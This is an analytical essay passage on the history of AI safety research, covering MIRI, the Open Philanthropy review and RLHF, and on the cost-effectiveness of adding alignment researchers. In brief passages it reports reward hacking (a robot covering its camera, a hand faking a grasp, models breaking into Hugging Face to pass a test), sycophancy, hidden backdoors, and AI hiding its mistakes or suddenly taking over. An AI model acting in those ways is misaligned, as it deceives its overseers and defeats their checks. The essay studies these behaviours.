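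### Mathematics for machines nobody had built

In 2013 the institute took the name MIRI and made research its main work. Its programme, called Agent Foundations, aimed to find out what good reasoning would mean for a very capable machine before anyone knew how to build one.

One problem was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes, so the statement that the trillionth digit of π is 7 should have a probability of 0 or 1. A machine that hasn't had time to calculate the digit should assign it 1/10. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI gave a precise account of this, which they called logical induction. They imagined a market in bets on mathematical statements, with prices between 0 and 1 that serve as probabilities. The prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits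 while risking a limited amount. They proved that a program can set such prices, but their program is far too slow to use.

Another problem was how a machine that designs a better machine could prove that whatever the new one proves is true. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that a consistent system of logic can't prove this about a system as strong as itself. In the simplest designs, each generation would therefore have to reason in a weaker logic than the one before, whereas in an intelligence explosion each generation is supposed to be more intelligent.

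Open Philanthropy reviewed the quality of this research unusually thoroughly. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers on all but one, logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up. Two people reviewed that result after a presentation. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. The reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Although MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, the advisers thought the five results together amounted to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

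The advisers also agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning. Ten years later, AI development seems to be following that scenario.

Still, the review has weaknesses. All four advisers (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) had just co-written a paper proposing a different approach to safety, so they weren't neutral between the two approaches. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the review is weak evidence about the research. But then almost nobody outside MIRI could tell whether the research was working, which Karnofsky had complained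 about in 2012.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It did so partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and partly to recognise MIRI's early work on describing the problem. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

### "Largely failed"

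In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, most of which it kept secret. It hoped to find a way of building AI whose thinking people could understand from the start, without the trial-and-error training that machine learning relies on. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that this project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then the executive director, wasn't sure whether to blame the staff, the difficulty of the subject or the theory, but he thought the work had gone too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

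After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made policy and public communication its main work in 2023. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" without an international effort to suspend the most advanced research.

MIRI deserves credit for saying plainly that its main project had failed, which research organisations rarely do. But the failure is weaker evidence about the problem than it looks. A reader who commented on MIRI's change of strategy estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it.

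Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that theory of this kind can solve alignment, and that if it can, a group as small as MIRI had a 20 per cent chance of managing it by 2020. MIRI's failure should then lower her first estimate only to about 44 per cent (0.5 × 0.8 divided by 0.9). But theory that would work after forty more years of effort isn't much use if superintelligent AI arrives in ten.

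### Problems in systems that exist

Open Philanthropy's four advisers had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with John Schulman and Dan Mané, and MIRI (2016) mentioned the paper when announcing its own grant. It describes five ways a learning system can cause accidents, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may cover its own camera. Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional supervision when to throw something away and when to ask. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but it could put a wet mop in an electrical socket while doing so. What it learned in an office may also be dangerous in a factory.

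Amodei and colleagues remarked that people could discuss such accidents without imagining superintelligence, and that imagining it could make the discussion needlessly vague. Anyone with a computer and a small learning system could start working on these problems right away.

Much of the paper's vocabulary is still in use. "Reward hacking", its term for the trick with the camera, is what researchers still call it when a model gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The models that broke into Hugging Face to do well on a test did something very similar. "Scalable oversight", the problem of supervising work that people can't check in full, is still central to the field. The paper's suggested remedies have lasted less well. One of them, penalising a system for changing its surroundings too much, seems to have had little influence on how language models are trained.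 So the paper's main contribution was to turn a worry into problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could recognise.

The following year Christiano, Leike and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which contained a method that worked. It deals with tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. A simulated robot moves about at random, and a person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, R. It assumes that

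chance that the person prefers clip 1 = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

so clips with equal scores each have an even chance, and a clip that scores one point higher wins about 73 per cent of the time. The robot then practises getting high scores from the reward model, the person compares some of the new clips, and the cycle repeats. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

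The researchers also saw the method fail in a way that fits Yudkowsky's warning about advice. The method rewards whatever people approve of, even when they approve of the wrong thing. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it. The computer scientist Aaron Roth puts these two papers at the top of the reading list for his graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*.

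Reinforcement learning from human feedback has had far more practical use than any other early safety research. It makes models much more likely to do what users ask, which is part of alignment, though perhaps the easiest part. It can also teach models to flatter people, and this problem has lasted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had given too much weight to signs of users' approval when training it.

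### Whether it would have come anyway

There are documented links between the early speculation and the later, more practical work. Christiano wrote papers with MIRI before he worked on preference learning. Amodei and Steinhardt went with Karnofsky to discuss MIRI's strategy in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't show that MIRI gave them their ideas. The 2017 paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in support of the concern that a system's objective may differ from what people value.

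But the method also had other sources. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for comparing scores in 1952. By 2011, machine learning researchers with no interest in superintelligence were already training simple systems on people's preferences. Companies also had an obvious commercial reason to make language models follow instructions. Somebody would very probably have developed the method anyway, perhaps a few years later.

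The speculation probably had more effect on who did the work and when. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* describes how AI safety grew from the hobby of "a few weird transhumanists" in the early 2000s into a respectable field with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. Companies would have taught their models to be helpful anyway, but they had less reason to hire people to study how a helpful model might deceive them. The people they hired for this had often read Yudkowsky or Bostrom first.

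A researcher who started in 2005 could have accomplished something, but more by describing the problem and interesting other people in it than by solving it. This weakens the case for starting early for anyone who wanted to do mathematics.

### What changed for Aaronson

Aaronson's move into the field is a good test of when it became workable, because he had long refused to work on it on the grounds that it wasn't. In his 2019 post *Book Review*, Aaronson says he had never ranked paperclip-making AIs among humanity's more urgent threats and saw them as a distraction from climate change. He had since moved closer to the people who worried about such AIs. Some of his reasons were personal, but one was the progress in deep learning, and another was that people working on AI risk had begun to publish papers with fairly approachable problems. He could imagine thinking about these "if quantum computing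 ever got boring". He noticed that the papers had begun to appear around the time his former student Christiano left quantum computing for AI safety. He still didn't know whether there was a risk worth worrying about, even over the next 500 years.

He joined OpenAI in 2022 and ended up staying two years. In a lecture that autumn, he said that progress in science needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory, and that AI safety had seemed to him to have neither. He said this had changed because researchers could now test their ideas on powerful models.

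Aaronson's essay *Reform AI Alignment* (2022) divides the field into Orthodox and Reform branches, names borrowed from Judaism. The Orthodox, such as Yudkowsky, worry mainly about a machine that hides its aims and then suddenly takes over. They see little point in studying current models, which they think are too unlike such a machine. Aaronson placed himself in the Reform branch, which worries at least as much about people misusing AI and expects trouble to build up gradually. Reformers regard research on existing systems as one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas are any good. If the Orthodox are right about a sudden takeover, though, researchers may learn the most important lesson too late to use it.

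Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI shows what he meant by a workable problem. He wanted to mark a model's text so that a program could later recognise it, without making the text worse. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, p, and normally picks one at random. In his scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model picks the word with the largest r^(1/p).

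This leaves the probabilities unchanged. The chance that a word's value is below x is x^p, because r^(1/p) is below x exactly when r is below x^p. For a word with probability p₁ to win with a value near x, all the others have to be below x. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the chance that it wins is

∫ p₁x^(p₁−1) · x^(1−p₁) dx = ∫ p₁ dx = p₁

with x running from 0 to 1. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, which somebody with the key can detect by adding up −ln(1 − r) over the text. Ordinary text averages 1 per word. Where the model was choosing between two equally likely words, the average is 1.5. Over 200 such words the totals would be about 200 and 300, and chance seldom moves the lower one by more than 30.

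The watermark is elegant, but a person can defeat it by having another program paraphrase the text. OpenAI built a prototype and didn't release it, while Google later put a related watermark into Gemini. Watermarking may help catch cheats and propagandists, but it does very little to control a superintelligence. Aaronson found a problem he could work on partly by choosing one some distance from the original worry.

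In 2025 he was building a group at the University of Texas at Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, and he has since taught a course on the subject. The theory now has some definite results, some of them discouraging. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody who trains certain kinds of model can hide a back door in them that no practical inspection would find. Safety researchers can learn from a theorem like this which guarantees not to look for. MIRI had hoped for theorems of that kind too, but the one Goldwasser and colleagues proved applies to machines that people already knew how to build.

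### How tractable alignment is now

A researcher with an idea about alignment can now often test it on a real model within weeks, which nobody could do in 2008. It is much less clear whether these tests together amount to a solution.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some of the more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models then almost completely stopped misbehaving in a test that used very different situations, fictional ones in which the AI itself faced the temptation. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training a model directly on situations like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits, so the score alone would have been misleading.

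In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, explaining the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow circumstances. Lindsey was describing a general pattern and Kutasov and colleagues were describing an exception, so both can be right. His team has some interest in concluding that training isn't enough, but people at a company that sells the model have no obvious motive to exaggerate how badly its training works.

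Researchers who have spent years on the problem still disagree about how hard it is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, who worked at several AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute before becoming chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation. Yudkowsky said he expected that neither existing human institutions nor any much like them could align superintelligence. Irving indicated strong disagreement with a hand signal.

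Experiments on current models can't easily settle this. Researchers learn from a model's mistakes when they can recognise them, but a superintelligence might make mistakes they can't recognise, or hide those they could recognise. Karnofsky asked in 2012 for safety work that could learn from feedback. Researchers now have plenty of feedback, but they may stop getting it once models reach the level of ability where they need it most.

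So alignment is tractable in the sense that more work brings more progress. Nobody has shown that it brings enough.

### Whether early attention backfired

Early warnings about superintelligence may also have made things worse by inspiring people to build it. In February 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

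Altman may have been teasing a critic, and he had an interest in sharing the responsibility, but other evidence supports parts of what he said. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the next year. In a May 2015 email to Musk, disclosed in their later legal dispute, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board. Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021.

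So at least two of the companies now racing to build superintelligence were founded partly out of fear of it. It's harder to say how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Google and Facebook were investing heavily in deep learning before OpenAI existed, and researchers at Google didn't need Bostrom's warnings to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without the early warnings, there would probably still have been a race, but it might have started later, perhaps with fewer people in it who worried about where it led.

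Preference learning has a similar problem. It helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use, and ChatGPT's success brought far more money into AI. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thought that holding it back would at best have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. That is plausible, but he was judging his own work, and people who wanted more time would have valued even a short delay.

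The early advocates may also have put off people they needed. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI drew some people to the subject and drove others away, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

These harms came mostly from publicity and from starting companies. There is no sign that MIRI's theorems helped anyone build AI faster. A researcher who worries about speeding up AI can withhold results that might help people build it, as MIRI did with most of its work after 2017. But then almost nobody else can find the mistakes, and when MIRI's unpublished work failed, other researchers had very little information about why.

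## How many researchers the problem should have, and when

In 2008 Aaronson thought he had less need to devote his life to the Singularity because a few people were already doing so. But he didn't say how many people the problem needed. A few might have been plenty, or only a thousandth of enough. To find out, we have to estimate how much good one more researcher would do there and compare it with what the same person would do elsewhere.

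### The three factors as a formula

Importance, tractability and neglectedness can be multiplied together once each has units. The essay *Against neglectedness*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the version that 80,000 Hours uses. With "researcher" as the unit of resources, it is:

- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
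- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra researcher

When we multiply the three, the share of the problem solved cancels, and so does the percentage increase in resources:

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done / extra researcher

Suppose that 50 people work on a disease that will kill 100,000 people unless somebody cures it, and that doubling the workforce would get a tenth of the way to a cure. One more researcher is a 2 per cent increase, which should solve about 0.2 per cent of the problem and save 200 lives. If 5,000 people already worked on the disease and the other numbers were the same, one more researcher would save two lives.

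80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times as much, which lets people add the scores. It treats a lead of four points as fairly convincing and a lead of three as close. The scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times as good to work on as others, which 80,000 Hours doesn't believe. It also warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, will usually score higher than a broad one, such as "global health". Likewise, "keeping AI agents inside their test environments" will look better than "the Singularity".

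The formula's units cancel whatever the world is like, so it can't show that neglected problems are better. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with very little justification, and this criticism has some merit. Neglectedness counts in full only if doubling the workforce solves about the same share of the problem whether ten people or ten thousand are working on it. If a subject needs a critical mass of people, the eleventh may achieve more than the first. 80,000 Hours accepts that this might happen in very small fields, but thinks diminishing returns are normal.

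### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, gave a reason to expect diminishing returns even on a problem that nobody has begun to solve. It depends only on not knowing how hard the problem is. His examples are building an economical fusion reactor, settling an old conjecture about prime numbers, building a superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values. People can make a fair estimate of what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but they don't know the difficulty of these problems even to the nearest factor of ten.

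Cotton-Barratt assumes that people solve a problem completely once they have put in a threshold amount of work, D, and that any less work achieves nothing. He measures D in researcher-years (one person's work for a year). As a rough test of ignorance, he suggests that no one should be more than 30 per cent confident that D lies between X and 10X, whatever the value of X. The simplest way to describe such ignorance is to spread the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale. D is then as likely to lie between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000, and every doubling of the total work has the same chance of success.

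Now suppose that people have spent x researcher-years without success and think the problem would take b at most. D must lie between x and b. On a scale of natural logarithms, this range has a length of ln(b) − ln(x), or ln(b/x). One more researcher-year covers about 1/x of that scale. The chance that it solves the problem is therefore 1/x divided by ln(b/x), and if a solution is worth V,

value of one more researcher-year = V / (x · ln(b/x))

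This expression contains all three factors. V is importance. Tractability is 1/ln(b/x), the chance of success for a given percentage increase in work. Neglectedness is 1/x, the fraction that one researcher-year adds to the work so far. Cotton-Barratt (2014) drew this connection in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, giving "tractability" a mathematical meaning it had lacked. Returns diminish here even without assuming that researchers do the easy parts first, because another year adds proportionally much more to what people have tried after ten years of failure than after ten thousand.

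A field often contains many separate problems, as Aaronson thought AI did when he spoke of a million little keys. Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts in *The law of logarithmic returns* that progress across such a field will also rise with the logarithm of the work, and supports this with data on drug approvals, manufacturing costs and the history of research.

The model has limits, most of which Cotton-Barratt points out himself. Its even spread up to b leaves out the possibility that a problem is impossible. The model also allows some chance of success in any given week, even though researchers may be able to see that they are nowhere near a solution.

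### A worked comparison

Suppose that solving some tractable problem is worth 1. Solving the problem of the Singularity has an expected value of 50 on the same scale, after allowing for the chance that no Singularity comes or that nobody uses the solution. The tractable problem will take 1,000 researcher-years at most, and people have spent 50. The Singularity problem might take as many as 100 million, and people have spent 100. These figures are only illustrative. One more researcher-year is then worth

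Singularity: 50 / (100 × ln 1,000,000) = 50 / (100 × 13.8) = 0.036

tractable problem: 1 / (50 × ln 20) = 1 / (50 × 3.0) = 0.0067

So the extra year does more than five times as much good on the Singularity, even though that problem might take 100,000 times as much work. The tractable problem is about 4.6 times as tractable and twice as neglected, but only a fiftieth as important. If researchers keep working on the Singularity without success and nobody does more work on the tractable problem, then after about 625 researcher-years an extra year would do more good on the tractable problem.

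The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption about the Singularity problem | Value of one more researcher-year (tractable problem: 0.0067) |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.036 |
| At most 10,000 researcher-years | 0.11 |
| At most a trillion researcher-years | 0.022 |
| 10 researcher-years spent so far | 0.31 |
| 1,000 researcher-years spent so far | 0.0043 |
| Expected value of 500 | 0.36 |
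| Expected value of 5 | 0.0036 |

Raising the upper limit on the Singularity's difficulty from ten thousand researcher-years to a trillion cuts the answer only by a factor of five, although people who argue about whether to work on the problem spend much of their time on how hard it is. The work done so far matters much more, but people can at least count it roughly. The answer is also proportional to the expected value, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Anyone who puts the expected value below about 9 should choose the tractable problem.

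The even spread of probability matters just as much. It implies a 5 per cent chance that the next hundred researcher-years will solve the problem, which Aaronson would surely have rejected in 2008. Suppose a sceptic is certain that the problem will take at least 10,000 researcher-years. One more year of work can then help only if the total reaches 10,000 before anybody needs the answer. If the total will reach 20,000 by then, with the difficulty spread evenly between 10,000 and 100 million, the extra year is worth about 0.0003, far less than a year on the tractable problem. If the total will stop at 9,000, the extra year is worth nothing. This seems to be the best way to put Aaronson's old view into numbers, but it depends on knowing that the problem is very hard, and Yudkowsky denied that anyone knew this.

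### When to do the work

Even if the problem deserves a thousand researcher-years, it may not deserve them now. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) weighs the reasons for waiting against the reasons for starting early.

His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer and then find that another danger was greater, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Waiting until people understood the problem better might have shown her this, which she had no way of knowing when she started.

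Work that changes a group's direction is worth more if it comes early, because the group then spends less time going the wrong way. The Singularity Institute's reversal in its first few years is a good example. People who are trained sooner can also use their training for longer. Early work can lead to more work later, too. Ord thinks an early hour spent persuading others to join could well bring a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Lastly, some research has to be done in sequence, which is a reason to start early. Ord is least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knows suggest starting a couple of years ahead, not decades.

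Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. So he recommended building up people, money and influence first, and leaving most direct research for later decades. He made an exception for early research that helps people judge whether the danger is real, or makes the subject respectable enough to attract others. The record of the early work fits this advice fairly well.

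But his advice assumed there was plenty of time. He relied on surveys in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that people should also consider how much their work would matter if those dates were wrong. Many more researchers will have worked on AI safety if AI comes late than if it comes soon, when nearly all the work will have been done by people already in the field. Because returns diminish, one more researcher today makes more difference if AI comes soon.

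He compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that. The value of the first divided by the value of the second is

(ratio of the probabilities) × (ratio of how well today's work would fit) × (total work if AI is late / total work if AI is early)

A handful of his colleagues estimated each part. Their median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early AI much less likely than late AI, but their estimates made preparing for it about three times as valuable. In another model, where work on a problem attracts more work and the total keeps growing exponentially, the result was 0.66, which slightly favours preparing for late AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the true figure lay between these two results.

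The estimates vary too widely to settle the question. The first model gives 0.12 with everybody's lowest answers and 153 with everybody's highest, and he says that swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the conclusion. His general point still holds, however, and he noticed a reason why people might neglect it. A researcher who prepares for early AI will probably look foolish, because in most cases it won't come early and people will say afterwards that it was never going to. That makes it hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on this work, even when it is a good bet.

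Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* starts from this uncertainty. He thinks nobody knows when AI will transform the world, or should feel sure of a date, and that the people working on it should plan their combined efforts as a portfolio. One researcher can't hedge much with a single career, but a thousand researchers can prepare for several dates at once.

### Dividing people among projects

Philosophers of science had already asked how a research community should divide its work. In a 1990 paper, Philip Kitcher considered scientists who can choose between rival approaches to the same problem. Suppose ten scientists have two approaches to choose from. The first has a 60 per cent chance of working if at least six people pursue it, and adding more people doesn't improve that chance. The second has a 30 per cent chance if four people pursue it. If each scientist simply chooses the more promising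 approach, all ten will pursue the first, and the community will have a 60 per cent chance of a solution. If they split six and four, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance is 72 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.7).

Kitcher observed that ambition can produce a better split than pure devotion to the truth. When all ten scientists work on the popular approach, each has a 6 per cent chance of getting the credit. If someone working alone on the other approach would have a 10 per cent chance, an ambitious scientist will switch. Michael Strevens (2003) used similar reasoning to defend the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The second person to discover something adds little to what society knows, so rewarding only the first encourages people to work where they're likely to add something.

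This mechanism didn't work well for the Singularity. Nobody could say what a solution would look like, so there was hardly any credit to win, and a young researcher risked ridicule. Credit also doesn't rise in proportion to what is at stake. A person may get about as much fame for a lovely theorem as for preventing a disaster, or even more, because nobody sees a disaster that was prevented. Strevens's argument is also weaker for safety research because a second team that repeats a safety test may find what the first team missed.

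The best division makes the last researcher on each problem equally valuable. In the worked comparison, the Singularity's value is fifty times as high as the tractable problem's, and the best division is about 625 researcher-years on the Singularity and 50 on the tractable problem, which gives the Singularity 93 per cent of the total. If its value is only five times as high, the best split is almost exactly even. Somebody can therefore believe that the Singularity matters much more than anything else and still want some people to work on other problems.

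The people who work on the problem should be those with a comparative advantage in it. Suppose that in one year a topologist could produce either 3 units of useful safety research or 12 units of topology, and a programmer could produce 2 units of either. The topologist is better at both, but she gives up 4 units of topology for each unit of safety research, while the programmer gives up only 1, so the programmer should switch first.

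Whether the topologist should also switch depends on how much safety research is worth. If one unit of safety research is worth 5 units of topology, her year is worth 15 in safety and 12 in topology, so she should switch. If it is worth only 3, she should stay. The value of extra safety research falls as more people do it, so she might be right to join the field when it has fifty people but not when it has five thousand.

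80,000 Hours says that the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. A difference like that can easily outweigh the factor of five in the worked comparison. On those figures, Aaronson would have been right to stay with quantum computing in 2008 if a year of his work there was worth more than about five times a year of his work on the Singularity, measured against what a typical researcher would do in each. He may well have been. (80,000 Hours also warns that people tend to underestimate how good they could get at something new, and how much they could come to care about it.)

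### The size of the field now

*Safety Research & Resources* counts about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 in AI governance and policy. In 2022 the two fields together had perhaps 400. The count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses many academics, and the true number could be several thousand.

The technical side has been growing by about 21 per cent a year. If it grew at that rate all along, people had put in roughly 3,500 researcher-years by the end of 2025, and will have put in more than 4,000 by the end of 2026. With x = 4,000 and the other figures unchanged, the worked comparison gives

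50 / (4,000 × ln 25,000) = 0.0012

This is less than a fifth of the value of a year on the tractable problem, and about a thirtieth of the original figure. The field would have passed the crossover point of 625 researcher-years in about 2016. Adding one more researcher now would be justified only if solving the problem were worth about 270 times as much as solving the tractable one, up from 9 times originally.

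People who fear extinction will answer that 270 is far too low, and the size of the stakes makes that a reasonable view. But they now have to rely on the problem's importance. When Yudkowsky told Baez in 2011 that practically nobody was working on making AI safe, his argument relied heavily on the problem being neglected, which is a weaker reason today.

But much of that work may not have addressed the problem that matters. Some went into theory that failed, and some into making chatbots more polite. If only a tenth of the work addressed that problem, x is 400, the value of one more year is 0.010, and the Singularity is ahead again. This shortage of relevant work is a better reason to join than the neglect of the field in general, but a newcomer would have to choose a question that the thousand or so people already in the field haven't worked on.

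The growth of the field also strengthens Cotton-Barratt's argument about early dates. If technical safety kept growing by 21 per cent a year, the total work done would reach about 9,000 researcher-years by 2030 and about 400,000 by 2050. On his model, an extra year of work is about 45 times as likely to make the difference if the solution is due in 2030 as if it is due in 2050. Growth will probably have to slow, but even if it falls to 10 per cent after 2030, the ratio is still about 12. So a researcher who thinks 2030 is a fifth as likely as 2050 may still do best to work as if the solution were due in 2030.

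Funding has grown much faster than the number of people. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grant-maker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

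Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
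| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others together | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The totals are roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion. They count some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list, and many of the figures are guesses. (Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here because Manifund includes a wider set of grants.) By November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of its grants for making society resilient to AI. Still, funding seems to have roughly tripled in a year. 80,000 Hours takes two points off a problem's score for neglectedness when spending on it rises tenfold, so by that measure this problem has lost about one point.

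When money triples and the workforce grows by perhaps a quarter, good researchers ought to become scarcer and more valuable. But people who want to join the field have trouble getting in. Some research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. According to Manifund, a project called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications when it gave away $1 million in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and it funded 33. So the field may mainly lack people with enough experience to choose good problems, train newcomers and run organisations. If so, a senior scientist who moves into the field could contribute many times as much as the average researcher, while one more promising graduate might mostly take a place that another would have filled.

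Funding for AI safety may soon grow again. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. That money would be spread across causes of every kind, but a twentieth of it would roughly double current spending on AI safety. Stan points out that, awkwardly, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

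Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers on whether society should give safety research higher priority, and the share who said yes rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. The answers don't show how much more safety research they wanted or which other research should shrink to make room for it, and the latest survey came before the recent rise in funding.

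### 80,000 Hours makes its choice

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while continuing to give careers advice on many others. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put nearly all its new effort into AI. Its reasons were that AGI might well arrive soon, that people had done fairly little to reduce the risks, and that there was still a chance to influence events before governments and companies settled on laws and habits.

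The organisation kept its old articles online and went on listing other jobs, but raised its standard for including them. It judges new work by how much it would help AI go better, so some work on biological weapons still qualifies. It admitted that it was "taking a bet" and that other causes would become more neglected because it would do little or no research on careers in them. It said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

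Some readers were sorry to lose an experienced and trusted general careers service, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. They worried that people who could have done excellent work on nuclear weapons or pandemics would no longer go into those fields, and that if AI progress stalled, the advice would look foolish for years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated level, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong.

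80,000 Hours advises a very small part of the world's workforce, so its decision need not repeat the mistake in Kitcher's example, where all ten scientists choose the same approach. If everyone else puts too little into AI safety, a small organisation can reasonably put everything into it, and the world's division of labour will still improve. The risk is that its audience contains a large share of the people who would otherwise have worked on other neglected causes. Those causes would then lose proportionally much more than AI safety gains.

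Its claim that people had done fairly little about the risks is also weaker than it was in April 2025, now that funding has tripled. The case for acting quickly is weaker too. Until early 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030, but the wording is now "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours still thinks 2030 is plausible but considers the five years after it more likely, and gives neither period more than an even chance. By Ord's reasoning, a few extra years make it more worthwhile to recruit and train people, as a careers organisation does. They also make it less urgent for someone halfway through good work in another field to drop it this year.

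## What changes when AI solves the tractable problems

Comparing the Singularity with a tractable problem assumed that people would solve the tractable one. That assumption became unsafe in 2026, at least in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI arranged the papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

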